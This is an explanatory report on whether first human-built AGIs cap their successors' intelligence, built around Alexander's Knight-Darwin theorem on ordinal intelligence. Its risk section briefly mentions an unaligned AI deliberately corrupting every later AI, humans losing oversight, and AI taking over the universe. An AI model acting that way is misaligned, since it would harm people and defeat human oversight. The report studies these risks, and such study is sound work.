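# Whether the First Human-Built AGIs Limit How Intelligent Their Successors Can Become

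## The question and what it would mean for a maker to limit its successors

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system able to attempt any well-defined intellectual task, including designing AI systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. He concluded that it could design even better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected such machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what design principles they would use.

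In this outline it makes no difference which machine comes first, so long as it is good enough. But humans will build the first AGIs with particular strengths and gaps, and later AGIs will descend from them, so a poor start might limit how intelligent their descendants can become. Samuel Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, proved that under idealized conditions an AGI working alone must outrank anything it makes on one measure of mathematical knowledge. In a footnote he raised the wider question of how the AGIs that humans first create relate to "how intelligent the offspring of those initial AGIs can be", and left it for later research. The question is still open. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists limitations of the starting AI among the things that could stall an intelligence explosion early, and treats it as unsettled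 whether all such explosions would end at the same level.

A founder is an AGI built by humans rather than by another AGI. Its offspring are the systems it builds, and its descendants are all the later systems in the same line. A lineage is a sequence of systems in which each helps to build the next, possibly alongside human researchers or other AGIs. A lineage is isolated if it receives no information from outside, which rules out fresh data, experiments and other makers, but not new hardware such as faster chips. Isolation matters because a descendant with access to a laboratory can learn biology there regardless of what its founder knew.

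Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Writers differ on how strictly to define it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who brought the term into use, reserved it for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks. By that standard, a line of chess programs that got better at chess with every generation, but no better at writing chess programs, wouldn't qualify. The process need not involve one program rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts joint work by AI agents, humans and automated evaluators, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It also warns that a growing AI share of the work doesn't by itself show such a loop. Ord uses the term more loosely still, including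 for cases where humans do almost everything and cases where the gains soon dwindle. His usage has the advantage here of leaving open how far the process goes.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to far beyond human intelligence through recursive self-improvement. This definition combines the speed of the rise with the level reached. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the term by speed, as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. Progress that fast could still stop at a modest level, and successive systems could eventually become far more intelligent even if each improvement came slowly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might come after human-level AI, separates how smart machines can get in principle from how quickly they will get smarter.

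### Four claims about makers and successors

"The first AGIs limit the later ones" could mean any of the following.

1. No child exceeds its parent, or the best of its parents if it has several. Call this the parent limit.
2. No descendant exceeds the best of the founders it descends from. Call this the founder limit.
3. The founders fix how high a lineage can go, though the ceiling may lie well above the founders themselves.
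4. The founders fix only how soon a lineage gets there. Every lineage can reach the same height in the end.

The parent limit implies the founder limit, since a line in which no system exceeds its builder can't rise above its founder. But the founder limit doesn't imply the parent limit. In a made-up lineage, the founder A builds B, B builds C, and C builds D. They score 60, 45, 55 and 58 out of 100 on how efficiently they learn unfamiliar games. C and D each outscore the system that built them, so the parent limit fails twice, but no system outscores A, so the founder limit holds. This could easily happen if A built B badly. B might be able to correct some of its own flaws when building C without being able to discover anything A didn't know.

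It takes a second lineage to tell whether a founder limits how high its successors can score or only affects how soon they get there. Suppose the first lineage had scored 60, 75, 90, 90 and then stayed at 90, which breaks both the parent limit and the founder limit. Suppose a second lineage starts from a weaker founder that scores 40. If it goes 40, 60, 75, 90 and also stays there, the weaker founder only delayed the lineage by one generation, which fits the fourth claim. If it goes 40, 55, 65, 65 and never passes 65 however long it runs, the founders have determined how high each lineage can go. Showing that a founder set its lineage's ceiling therefore requires a comparison with what a different founder would have led to under the same conditions, however long the original lineage has run.

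All four claims are about what is possible, so a weak child is poor evidence for any of them. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a small trial in which he, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train from scratch as large a language model as its environment allowed. The system did the whole job from a single high-level prompt, and when he asked for improvements it tried many, apparently with some success. The child was nowhere near as capable as its parent, which Conitzer found unsurprising given how small the model had to be and how much scale matters. The parent might have done far better with more chips, so the trial puts no upper bound on what it could build. A child that beats its parent on a given measure is much stronger evidence, because a single case refutes the parent limit for that measure. If the pair was isolated,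 outside information cannot explain the gain.

### The answer depends on the measure

The example so far has used one score, but people disagree about what to score, and at least three kinds of measure are in use.

The most familiar measure of intelligence is task performance. In practice, benchmarks measure it as the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system can solve. The theoretical version is the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Genewein and colleagues use this score to give their terms some grounding.

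A second kind is efficiency of learning. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. This means capability per unit of input, where the inputs include training data, computing power and whatever knowledge the designers built in. A child that runs on ten times its parent's hardware may outperform it at most tasks and still be no more intelligent in this sense.

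Alexander's measure, ordinal intelligence, measures mathematical knowledge. An ordinal is a number that marks a position in an order, and the ordinals continue past the finite numbers. An agent's score is the smallest ordinal above all those it knows how to name by a program. Alexander doesn't claim it is the one true measure of intelligence, and he concedes that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. He also allows that a child with a lower score than its parent could work faster and seem better at solving problems.

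Here are the same four systems on all three. The numbers are invented, and higher is better in every column.

| System | Tasks solved out of 100 | Efficiency at learning unfamiliar games | Level of mathematical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (founder) | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 65 | 45 | 31 |
| C | 80 | 55 | 22 |
| D | 92 | 58 | 9 |

On tasks, every child beats its parent and both limits fail. On learning, the parent limit fails and the founder limit holds. On mathematical knowledge, both hold. Two people may therefore agree on the facts even if one cites the first column to show that there is no limit and the other cites the last to show that there is one. No column measures the ability to design better AI systems, which is how a lineage advances. The other measures are relevant only to the extent that they correlate with that ability, and how closely they do is an empirical question.

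Even if people agree on how to rank systems, they still have to choose a numerical scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo points, the usual rating. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and on that scale the same progress is exponential. The choice of scale therefore affects claims that gains are shrinking or growing from one generation to the next. It doesn't affect the parent limit or the founder limit, because they depend only on the order of the systems, which rescaling doesn't change.

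Ceilings can mislead in a similar way, because a percentage score can't rise above 100 however much the system improves. Ord compares two measures of the same system's reliability. As the share of correct answers approaches 100%, the average time between mistakes goes to infinity, so one graph flattens while the other rises steeply. That system could still lack creativity or need far too many examples to learn anything new. A lineage that levels off on a benchmark may therefore have reached only the benchmark's maximum score, not a limit on its intelligence.

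### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

If the founder limit held for the abilities that make an AI system dangerous, people could limit every later system by choosing the first ones. They could build founders that are weak in those abilities, test them thoroughly, and rely on the results for all their successors. Alexander suggests something similar when he notes that, if humankind built only one AGI, his theorem would constrain how far it could reproduce. If founders instead set a limit above their own level, the choice of founder still matters a great deal, but testing the founder won't reveal where that limit is. If founders affect only how soon their successors become more intelligent, a modest founder would only delay them. And if there is no limit, testing the first generation would reveal little about what later ones could do.

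The founder limit would not by itself make later systems safe. The best founder might already be dangerous. A limit on mathematical knowledge also doesn't limit how fast systems run or how many there are, and a million fast copies of a system that ranks below its founder could do a lot of harm. Even a founder that sets no limit on its successors' ability might shape them in other ways. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, deliberately corrupt every AI after it.

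The fourth claim matters because speed is itself a danger. Ord points out that bigger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Chan and colleagues add that progress could outrun society's capacity to adapt, that humans could lose the opportunity and expertise to oversee the work, and that whoever led the process could escape the usual checks on power. They include human extinction among the most extreme possible outcomes.

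These questions are far from settled. Conitzer describes an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity holes to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the list was so broad because people had different outcomes in mind. The process might stall and leave somewhat better AI of the present kind. If it took off, he sees three possible levels: a much more powerful version of today's AI that stays mostly in the digital world; AI that acts directly in the physical world, running factories and robots, but reasons in terms humans can follow; and AI whose way of conceiving the world is beyond human understanding. He argues that there are no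 clear frameworks for predicting which of these to expect, and he isn't sure that anyone has given much thought to what the outcome would depend on.

The first human-built AGIs, or founders, may be one thing that limits how intelligent their successors can become. If they are, the fizzle becomes much more likely, at least for founders near human level. The level reached would then depend on whose system starts the process, and a delay spent choosing a better-understood founder could change that level. If founders determine only the timing, every lineage eventually reaches the same level, and the conditions that Conitzer's group was looking for would have to hold at that level.

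Laboratories say that the process has partly begun. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI uses AI agents in training, evaluating and securing future models, that Google uses AI in almost all work involving code or technical design, and that AI writes most of Anthropic's approved code. Outsiders can check little of this. In November 2026 METR, which measures AI abilities, published an assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. These lineages are far from isolated, since human researchers still supervise the work and the models still train on human data.

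## The view that a maker working alone must outrank what it makes

The parent limit holds that no child exceeds its parent. For one idealized kind of system, there is a proof that the child must rank strictly below the parent. Alexander gave the rigorous version in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) and a less formal one in the 2020 paper that raised the question of founders and their offspring. The proof takes six short steps and needs no background in logic, but it depends on an unusual way of scoring intelligence, which starts with some very simple computer programs.

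### Programs that name ordinals

An AGI at least as smart as its human designers should be able to do what they did and write another AGI. To model this simply, Alexander needed a kind of program that prints only programs of its own kind. "A program that prints programs" is too weak a definition, because the printed programs may not be able to write software themselves. "A program that prints programs that print programs" has the same problem one level later, and so does every longer version.

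He defines a program as an ordinal notation if everything it prints is an ordinal notation, and takes the notations to be the smallest collection of programs obeying this rule. The definition has a starting point, even though it sounds circular. A program that prints nothing qualifies because it has no outputs that could break the rule, and the other notations are built up from there. The word "smallest" excludes programs such as one that prints its own text, which would qualify only if it already qualified.

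Each notation names an ordinal, namely the smallest ordinal above all those that its outputs name. The first few go like this:

- The program "End" stops at once and prints nothing. It names 0.
- The program "Print('End')" prints the program "End" and then stops. It names 1.
- A program that prints "Print('End')" names 2, and further layers of printing give 3, 4 and so on.
- A short loop prints "End", then "Print('End')", then the program for 2, and carries on forever. Its outputs name every whole number. The smallest ordinal above all of those is ω (omega), the first infinite ordinal.
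- A program that prints the text of that loop names ω+1, and a program that prints that program names ω+2.

The loop never finishes running, but its text fits on one line, so even a very short program can name an infinite ordinal.

A loop that starts from the ω program and keeps adding layers names ω·2, the first ordinal after ω+1, ω+2 and all the rest. Nested loops reach ω². Alexander leaves the reader to find programs for ω to the power ω and for a much larger ordinal, ε₀, and then to think of ways to go far beyond that. No program can print all the notations and nothing else, because that program would itself be a notation. It would have to print itself, so the ordinal it names would have to be larger than itself.

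### Scoring a system by what it knows

These programs make it possible to work out a system's ordinal intelligence, which is the smallest ordinal above all those it knows how to name. A system that knows the notations for all finite ordinals and nothing higher scores ω. If it also knows that the program for ω is a notation, it scores at least ω+1.

The system has to know that a program is a notation, which can be much harder than writing the program. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, printing "End" for each one that is the sum of two primes and its own text for any that isn't. This program is a notation only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a system can't know that the program is a notation without knowing that the conjecture is true.

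Here, a system "knows" a fact if it would list that fact when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows. Alexander also assumes that the system knows whatever follows logically from what it knows, however long the deduction. He presents this as an idealization like the frictionless plane in physics. So a system that could prove a theorem in a second and one that would need a billion years both count as knowing it.

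Actual AI systems are more than lists of facts because they also act and learn, so Alexander proposes a thought experiment to apply the score to them. Somebody orders a system to do nothing but state true facts in a small formal language about programs and notations, then cuts off all its inputs. The experiment would fail with some systems, and he imagines one that asserts that 1 equals 0 out of spite and another too despondent to finish its deductions. The rest get a score, but only for the moment of isolation, since they might have learned more if left connected.

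### The theorem and its proof

Suppose one AGI, the parent, makes another, the child. The theorem gives the parent the higher ordinal intelligence if four conditions hold:

- The parent is truthful, meaning that everything it knows is true.
- The child is truthful.
- The parent knows the child's code.
- The parent knows that the child is truthful.

The 2019 version states its background assumptions more explicitly. It assumes that both systems know everything that follows from what they know, that a machine could list everything either one knows, and that both know the rule that a program is a notation if all its outputs are notations.

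None of these conditions requires the parent to have made the child. Making the child matters only because a lone maker would presumably have the knowledge that the theorem requires. Alexander cites a remark by the logician Kurt Gödel that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". If the child is a neural network, its code would include the millions or billions of numbers set by training. The proof requires only that the parent have a complete copy of this code, which it could have without understanding it. Knowing that the child is truthful is much harder, because a copy of a network is no evidence that the network is right. Whether a maker needs to know this is a separate dispute.

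The proof runs as follows.

1. Imagine someone ordering the child to spend eternity listing every program that it knows to be a notation.
2. The child is itself a program, so some program could print that list. The parent knows the child's code and can write such a program by pasting the code into a general simulator that gives the order to whatever system it contains. Call the result P.
3. The parent knows that the child is truthful, so it knows that everything on the list really is a notation.
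4. The parent therefore knows that P prints nothing but notations. By the definition, P is a notation too, and the parent knows this.
5. P names the smallest ordinal above everything on the child's list. That ordinal is the child's ordinal intelligence.
6. So the parent knows how to name the child's score. Its own score lies above every ordinal it knows how to name, and so above the child's.

For example, suppose the child knows all the finite notations and the ω program, and nothing higher. Its score is ω+1. P prints all of those programs, so P names ω+1, and a parent that knows that P is a notation scores at least ω+2.

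Alexander also applies the theorem to a system that rewrites itself, treating the old version as the parent and the new version as the child. The old version must know the new one's code and truthfulness in advance. He also considers a parent that chooses its child's design at random. If the parent knows that the child will be truthful whichever design comes up, it must know that every design it might pick is truthful, and it therefore outranks all of them.

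### Why a line of lone parents has to end

If scores could be fractions, a lineage could halve its score in every generation and never reach zero. This can't happen with ordinals, because every descending sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps. The crucial case is ω, the smallest infinite ordinal. There is no "ω minus 1", and everything below ω is a finite number, so any drop from ω leaves only finitely many further steps.

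Here is an invented lineage in which every parent works alone and meets all the conditions of the theorem.

| Generation | Ordinal intelligence | What it knows to be notations |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | ω+2 | Everything up to the program for ω+1 |
| Child | ω+1 | Everything up to the program for ω |
| Grandchild | ω | All the finite notations |
| Great-grandchild | 1,000,000 | The notations for 0 to 999,999 |
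| At most a million generations later | 0 | None |

The great-grandchild could have scored a number with a trillion digits instead of a million, so nobody can tell from the founder's score how many generations will follow. But once a descendant scores below ω, its score is the maximum number of generations that can follow it. A system that scores 0 can't have a child that meets the conditions, since no score is lower.

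A real AGI wouldn't start as low as ω+2, because any competent reasoner that knows one program is a notation can add another layer of printing, and then write a loop that adds layers forever. A higher starting point allows a longer lineage. From ω·2, for instance, a lineage could fall to ω plus a million, count down to ω, and then fall to any finite number, but it still can't go on forever.

Alexander named the result after the Knight-Darwin law, a principle in biology named after Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin. Darwin and his contemporaries noticed that plants that seem to fertilize only themselves occasionally cross with others, for example when a storm damages the part that normally keeps the pollen in. In modern terms, the law is that no endless sequence of organisms exists in which each is the sole parent of the next. The version for AGIs is that no endless sequence of truthful AGIs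 exists in which each makes the next, knowing the new AGI's code and that it is truthful. If every maker knows its child to be truthful and the line never ends, some of the children must have had more than one maker.

The theorem's conditions can all hold at once, so it isn't vacuous. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) describes an earlier form of the result from Alexander's dissertation. It concerns ordered families of idealized machines in which each machine knows the code of those below it and knows that they are truthful. Such families exist if the order has no endless descending chain. If it has one, no such family exists in which the machines also know some basic facts about ordinals.

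Mathematical logic contains some apparent counterexamples. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, note that logicians can construct endless chains of correct mathematical theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction. But they also prove that, above a modest minimum strength, no endless chain exists in which each theory proves the stronger claim that the next proves only true statements of a certain kind, roughly those that begin "for every set of whole numbers". The claim that a program is an ordinal notation is equivalent to a statement of that kind. Alexander replies in a footnote that similar chains work only in weaker languages than an AGI would understand. The contrast between the two results suggests that an endless line of AGIs might be possible if each parent had to know only that its child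 would never contradict itself.

### Is it intelligence or only mathematical knowledge?

Asking for large ordinals is an unusual way to test intelligence, and Alexander accepts that an AGI could be good at solving problems and poor at this. He replies that an AGI should be able to attempt any reasonable well-defined task, including this one, so the score measures at least one aspect of its abilities. He also thinks the task draws on pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalize. Someone who finds a trick for naming one ordinal can repeat it, as with the layers of printing, but getting well beyond what repetition can reach takes a new idea. In 2019 he conjectured that each such leap requires strictly greater intelligence than the ones before, though he called the conjecture informal and offered no proof.

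He compares the ordinal notations to a ladder. A short ladder couldn't distinguish between the many systems able to reach the top. Even an endless ladder is a poor test if some systems can climb as high as they like. The ordinal notations avoid both problems because no system can list them all, so every system has a rung it can't reach.

This makes the score a good test of mathematical strength. Logicians measure the strength of mathematical theories in a similar way, and Pakhomov and Walsh show that ranking sufficiently strong theories by which can prove the correctness of which others gives the same ordinals as the standard measure. The score is a less convincing test of intelligence, because it depends on what a system has heard as well as on how well it thinks. In one of Alexander's examples, a system that hears from its mathematics professor that ε₀ is an ordinal, and trusts the professor,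 gets the same credit as one that worked it out. Alexander also notes that some very intelligent people don't know what the ordinal numbers are.

Alexander (2021) also surveys other formal measures in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*. They are based on how fast mathematical functions grow and extend an earlier proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. The proof that a parent outranks its child relies on the definition of ordinal notations, so it doesn't automatically carry over to a different measure.

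The most important limitation, which Alexander himself concedes, is that a lower-ranking child may be faster than its parent and seem better at solving problems. It may even be too fast for the parent to feasibly simulate. But its descendants' knowledge must still degenerate unless they get outside help. He compares this to a mathematical game devised by the logicians Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris, in which a player cuts off the heads of a hydra, the many-headed monster of Greek myth. The hydra seems to grow as the player cuts, but it always dies if the player keeps going.

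The concession covers most of the abilities people worry about in a powerful AI system, such as designing weapons or breaking into computers. It also covers much of what AI research requires, which is finding good designs in a reasonable time rather than proving things given unlimited time.

### What if the parent cannot afford to simulate the child?

In step 2 of the proof, the parent writes a program that contains a simulation of the child. If the child is enormous, the parent might never be able to run that program. Alexander replies that it doesn't need to, because pasting one piece of text into another takes almost no computation, and programmers routinely combine and reason about functions without executing them. This is correct, so step 2 does not rely on unlimited computing power.

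But it also shows that the parent's advantage may amount to little. P names an ordinal above everything on the child's list, and the parent knows this without having seen the list. This is like a contest to name the largest number in which one player may write "one more than whatever my opponent is going to say". That player wins every round without learning anything about large numbers. In the same way, the child might discover a new method of naming ordinals, or an important theorem, and the parent would get credit for it through P without understanding it. On the idealized definition, the parent knows anything it could deduce in unlimited time, but a parent with limited time would still learn something new from the child's discovery.

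### Can't a system simply copy itself?

An AGI that has its own code can print the code and start a second copy. The copy has the same ordinal intelligence as the original, so the parent doesn't outrank its child. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only if the parent knows that the child is truthful. According to Alexander, a truthful system that knows its own code can't know this about its copy, because it would then know that it is truthful itself, which is impossible for such a system.

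This view rests on a result of the logician William Reinhardt. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives a short proof. Suppose a truthful system knows its own code and knows that it is truthful. Using the code, it can formulate a sentence G that amounts to "this system will never list G among the things it knows". If G were false, the system would list a falsehood, which a truthful system cannot do, so G must be true. But the system knows both facts used in this argument, so it can also conclude that G is true and add G to its list. That makes G false, which is a contradiction. Therefore, no truthful system can know both its own code and that it is truthful.

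A machine can know its own code without knowing that it is truthful, and the reverse is also possible. Alexander constructs an idealized example of each.

This reply limits what the theorem shows, though. A system can reproduce by copying itself without degenerating, so a lineage of perfect copies could continue forever at the founder's level, with no outside help and only one parent per generation. The theorem therefore shows that isolated lineages with lone parents must decline if each parent knows its child to be truthful, but not that all such lineages must.

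### What if the child goes on learning?

A parent AGI may know its child's code when it finishes writing it, but the child can then learn things the parent never knew. Alexander answers that at any given moment the child has made only finitely many observations, so somebody could tell the parent about all of them before comparing the two, and the parent would again outrank the child.

That comparison helps the parent a good deal, because it assumes the parent has everything the child has learned. The parent as it was when it built the child might well rank below the child as it is now. If a child can surpass its founder in this way, the founder's original level sets no limit on descendants that have access to the outside world. Alexander's answer works best for an isolated lineage, which has no outside observations to pass on.

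### From an argument against the intelligence explosion to an argument for collaboration

In 2019 Alexander presented the theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He argued that a system that designs another presumably knows the new system's code. If it wants the new system to be highly intelligent, it should make sure that the new system believes no mathematical falsehoods. The theorem's conditions then hold, and the new system ranks lower than its designer. Under these assumptions, a system cannot design a more intelligent one, so an intelligence explosion cannot begin.

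He had a second argument for readers who reject his measure, based on a result that doesn't involve intelligence. No endless sequence of systems can exist in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next. He wrote that this seems to "disprove, or at least severely limit" the possibility of an explosion, but elsewhere in the same paper he concluded only that an explosion is not inevitable.

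The mathematics supports only the weaker conclusion, that a line of systems must eventually end. The line could still run for a million generations, each faster and more effective than the last. That would satisfy the theorem at every step and still be an intelligence explosion by the definitions that matter for catastrophic risk.

The 2019 paper does give the founder limit some support of a different kind, by showing that endless improvement is compatible with a ceiling. Alexander imagines a master system that forever designs better subordinates, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, but all deliberately less intelligent than the master. If intelligence were an ordinary number and every improvement added at least one point, the subordinates would eventually overtake any master. If intelligence is measured with ordinals, they need not, because scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on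 rise forever without reaching ω. So even if each new system clearly improves on the last, it doesn't follow that one will eventually surpass the founder.

By 2020 Alexander was presenting the same theorem with a different emphasis. He wrote that the results might at first glance suggest skepticism about an intelligence explosion, then turned immediately to a loophole he had mentioned only at the end of the earlier paper: two AGIs could build a child together, each keeping its part of the code secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem wouldn't apply to either. On this reading, AGIs must sometimes collaborate if a line of trusted successors is to continue indefinitely. He speculated that researchers might therefore prioritize systems that work with others, and that an AGI that believed it was the only entity in the universe would be limited in its ability to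 reproduce.

Because of the loophole, the theorem's proof doesn't rule out two collaborators producing a child more intelligent than either of them, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that they would.

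## What follows when there are several first AGIs

Whether collaborators can outrank the first generation depends on who made them. Alexander's proof answers part of this question, because it applies whenever one system knows another's code and knows that the other is truthful, no matter who built it. Alexander calls this "total endorsement" or, in plainer terms, one system can vouch for another. Rank here always means ordinal intelligence, which does not measure speed.

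### One founder

If humans build a single AGI, isolate it and let it start a lineage, every descendant that the AGI can vouch for ranks below it, no matter how many generations separate them.

The founder can often establish that a system it didn't build is truthful. If it knows its child's code, and nothing from outside reaches the child, it can work out the code the child would write when told to build a successor, the founder's grandchild. If the child knows that the grandchild is truthful, the founder can find that fact on the list of things the child knows, and it already knows that everything on the list is true.

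Suppose the founder builds two AGIs, which then build a child together. If each keeps its part of the code secret from the other, the proof doesn't show that the child ranks below either of them. But the founder knows how both of them work and can infer what each would write. Alexander points out in a footnote that the child must therefore rank below the founder, its grandparent, provided the founder can infer the child's code and truthfulness from those of the parents. He suggests a broader version of the Knight-Darwin law, which would rule out any infinite sequence in which each member is the only grandparent of the next.

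On this measure, a lineage with one founder can break the parent limit and still obey the founder limit. The child of two collaborators may outrank both of them, as long as it ranks below the founder that made them.

### Founders with no common maker

If humans build two founders separately, their child can outrank both of them, as a small example shows, and it has no grandparent that could outrank it. The example's scores are invented and far lower than a real AGI's would be.

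- Founder A knows all the finite notations. It also knows a method that turns any notation into one for an ordinal twice as large. Doubling a finite number only gives another finite number, so A scores ω.
- Founder B knows that the program for ω is a notation, and it can add layers of printing to get ω+1, ω+2 and so on. It doesn't know the doubling method, so it scores ω·2.
- Their child knows the program that results from doubling ω once, knows that it is a notation, and can add layers to it. The child scores ω·3.

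A knows that if the program for ω is a notation, so is the doubled program, and B knows that the program for ω is a notation. Together they can deduce that the doubled program is a notation. Neither founder could have deduced this alone, even with unlimited time, because each lacks a premise that it can't derive from what it knows.

B has to contribute knowledge about notations or something comparably strong. A fact of ordinary arithmetic isn't enough. Suppose, for example, that A knew that some program was a notation if Goldbach's conjecture was true. A wouldn't need B's help, because it could rewrite the program so that each layer of printing checks more even numbers than the layer before and stops if it finds a counterexample. If the conjecture is false, the layers run out after finitely many steps, so the new program is a notation either way. If the conjecture is true, the new program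 names the same ordinal as the old one.

### A weaker limit from pooled knowledge

Alexander gives no limit for first AGIs with separate origins. His proof does support a weak limit, although the argument for it is this report's inference and not a published result.

1. Take everything that any of the founders knows at the moment the lineage becomes isolated, and add everything that follows from those facts taken together. Call this the pool.
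2. In the formal version of the proof, Alexander treats a system simply as the set of statements it knows. The proof therefore applies to the pool as it would to a system, even if no actual AGI knows everything in it. If the founders are truthful and mean the same things by their words, everything in the pool is true.
3. If the pool contains the child's code and the fact that the child is truthful, the proof places the child below the pool.

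In the example, the pool contains both the doubling method and the program for ω. Repeated doubling gives ω·2, ω·4, ω·8 and so on, so the pool scores ω². The child scores ω·3, which is higher than either founder's score but lower than the pool's.

So the founders set a ceiling that may be well above their own levels, and testing each one separately won't reveal it. Suppose A's method left finite numbers finite but turned the program for ω into one for the far larger ordinal ε₀. A and B would have the same scores as before, but the pool would score more than ε₀.

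Founders can also make their pool outrank each of them by trusting each other. A truthful system can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. But founder A might know its own code while founder B knows that A is truthful, just as a student may trust a professor without knowing how the professor's brain works. The pool then contains both facts about A, so it outranks A. If A also knows that B is truthful, and B knows its own code, the pool outranks B as well.

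This kind of mutual trust requires some secrecy. If each founder knew the other's full code and knew that the other was truthful, each would have to outrank the other, which is impossible. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) shows that every member of an idealized group can know the code of every member, including its own, as long as trust runs only one way, down an order with no endless descents. Founders that trust each other would therefore need some secrecy like that in Alexander's loophole, even though the secret code there looks like a trick for avoiding the theorem.

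If one founder can vouch for all the others, it already knows everything they know, so pooling their knowledge adds nothing and the founder limit applies again. The same is true of a group of exact copies. The number of founders hardly affects the ceiling, which depends on how much each founder knows that the others don't.

The pooled limit extends to later generations under three conditions:

- No information enters the lineage after the founders' knowledge is pooled.
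- No new founder joins.
- In every generation, the combined knowledge of a child's parents includes the child's code and the fact that it is truthful.

If these conditions hold, the founders' pooled knowledge is enough to vouch for their children, so it includes everything those children know. That includes whatever the children jointly know about their own children, so the pool is also enough to vouch for the grandchildren, and the same reasoning applies to each later generation. Every descendant therefore ranks below the same pool. The guarantee ends wherever parents build something that their combined knowledge is not enough to vouch for.

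### What outside information changes

Isolation matters in all these cases. A single founder's rank limits its descendants only if they learn nothing that the founder couldn't have worked out. If one of two sibling collaborators learns a theorem from a human mathematician and builds it into their child, the grandparent can no longer infer the child's whole code. With several founders, anything a descendant learns from outside may be outside the pool.

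Adding the new information to the founder's knowledge or to the pool restores the limit at a higher level. The lineage has a ceiling again if new information eventually stops arriving, but if it never stops, the first generation's knowledge sets no fixed ceiling.

How much a piece of information raises the ceiling depends on how intelligence is measured. The results of a drug trial might greatly improve a system's performance at medicine without adding to its knowledge of ordinals. A mathematics lecture could raise its ordinal intelligence at once, if the system trusts the lecturer. But as Alexander notes, a well-behaved system that trusts a badly behaved one can pick up its errors. If a falsehood gets into the pool this way, the pool is no longer truthful and the proof doesn't apply to it.

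Human help could be as small as a single sentence. Suppose a founder knows its own code, and a human it has good reason to trust correctly tells it that it is truthful. The founder can't know this about its current self, but receiving the message changes it slightly. The changed system can know both the code and the truthfulness of its earlier self, so by Alexander's theorem it outranks that earlier self. A human could then tell the changed system that it, too, is truthful.

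Outside information might still arrive slowly. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes what a system knows from how well it reasons, and proposes that the need to verify ideas by experiment is what limits the speed of progress. A lineage of AGIs with a laboratory might have no logical limit on its intelligence but still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

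### Whether humans can vouch for the founders

If the humans who built a founder could vouch for it, the theorem would place that founder, and every descendant it could vouch for, below humanity. Alexander (2018) makes an argument of this kind in *Mathematical Shortcomings in a Simulated Universe*. He imagines that humans program a simulated civilization and send down a monolith with a keyboard. The monolith carries a request that the inhabitants keep recording the strongest mathematical axioms they can think of and never record a false one.

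The programmers know the source code, so without running the simulation they can infer a program that lists every axiom the inhabitants would ever record. If they could trust the list, they would also know that everything on it is true, and that truth goes beyond the list. The civilization's recorded mathematics must therefore be untrustworthy or weaker than the programmers' own, even if they give the inhabitants huge brains and vast energy reserves. The programmers could reward strong axioms, which makes errors more likely, or penalize errors, which makes the inhabitants timid. Alexander concludes that no programmable balance of the two would produce a civilization that was smarter than its makers and that they could trust.

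Real AI developers are in a much worse position than these programmers. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a modern system's behaviour emerges from its code, training data, weights (the numbers set by training), random seeds, software tools and hardware, and increasingly from changes it has made to itself. A developer that kept a complete copy of the finished system wouldn't need to recreate its training. But the copy would have to include everything that affects the system's answers, and competing companies would have to share their copies before any one group of humans knew the code of all the founders.

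The requirement to know that the founder is truthful is a bigger obstacle, because nobody can currently show that a large trained network will state only truths. Humans also believe falsehoods, including mathematical ones. Alexander imagines humanity choosing one axiom every thousand years, with every possible precaution, and never revising it. He suspects these precautions would fail unless they also made the axioms weak.

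So the theorem doesn't place founders below humanity. It also doesn't make humanity the common grandparent of all AGIs, which would have put a single limit on every lineage. Even founders from the same company count as separate for this purpose, unless some truthful system can vouch for them all.

### More variety or less?

Alexander draws two opposite suggestions from his result. Darwin used the Knight-Darwin law to support the broader thesis that a species survives through interbreeding among many members. By analogy, people who want robust AGIs should perhaps create a wide variety of them, so that the AGIs can build more AGIs together. People who worry more about losing control should perhaps limit variety, in the extreme case by building only one AGI or by isolating different AGIs perfectly from each other.

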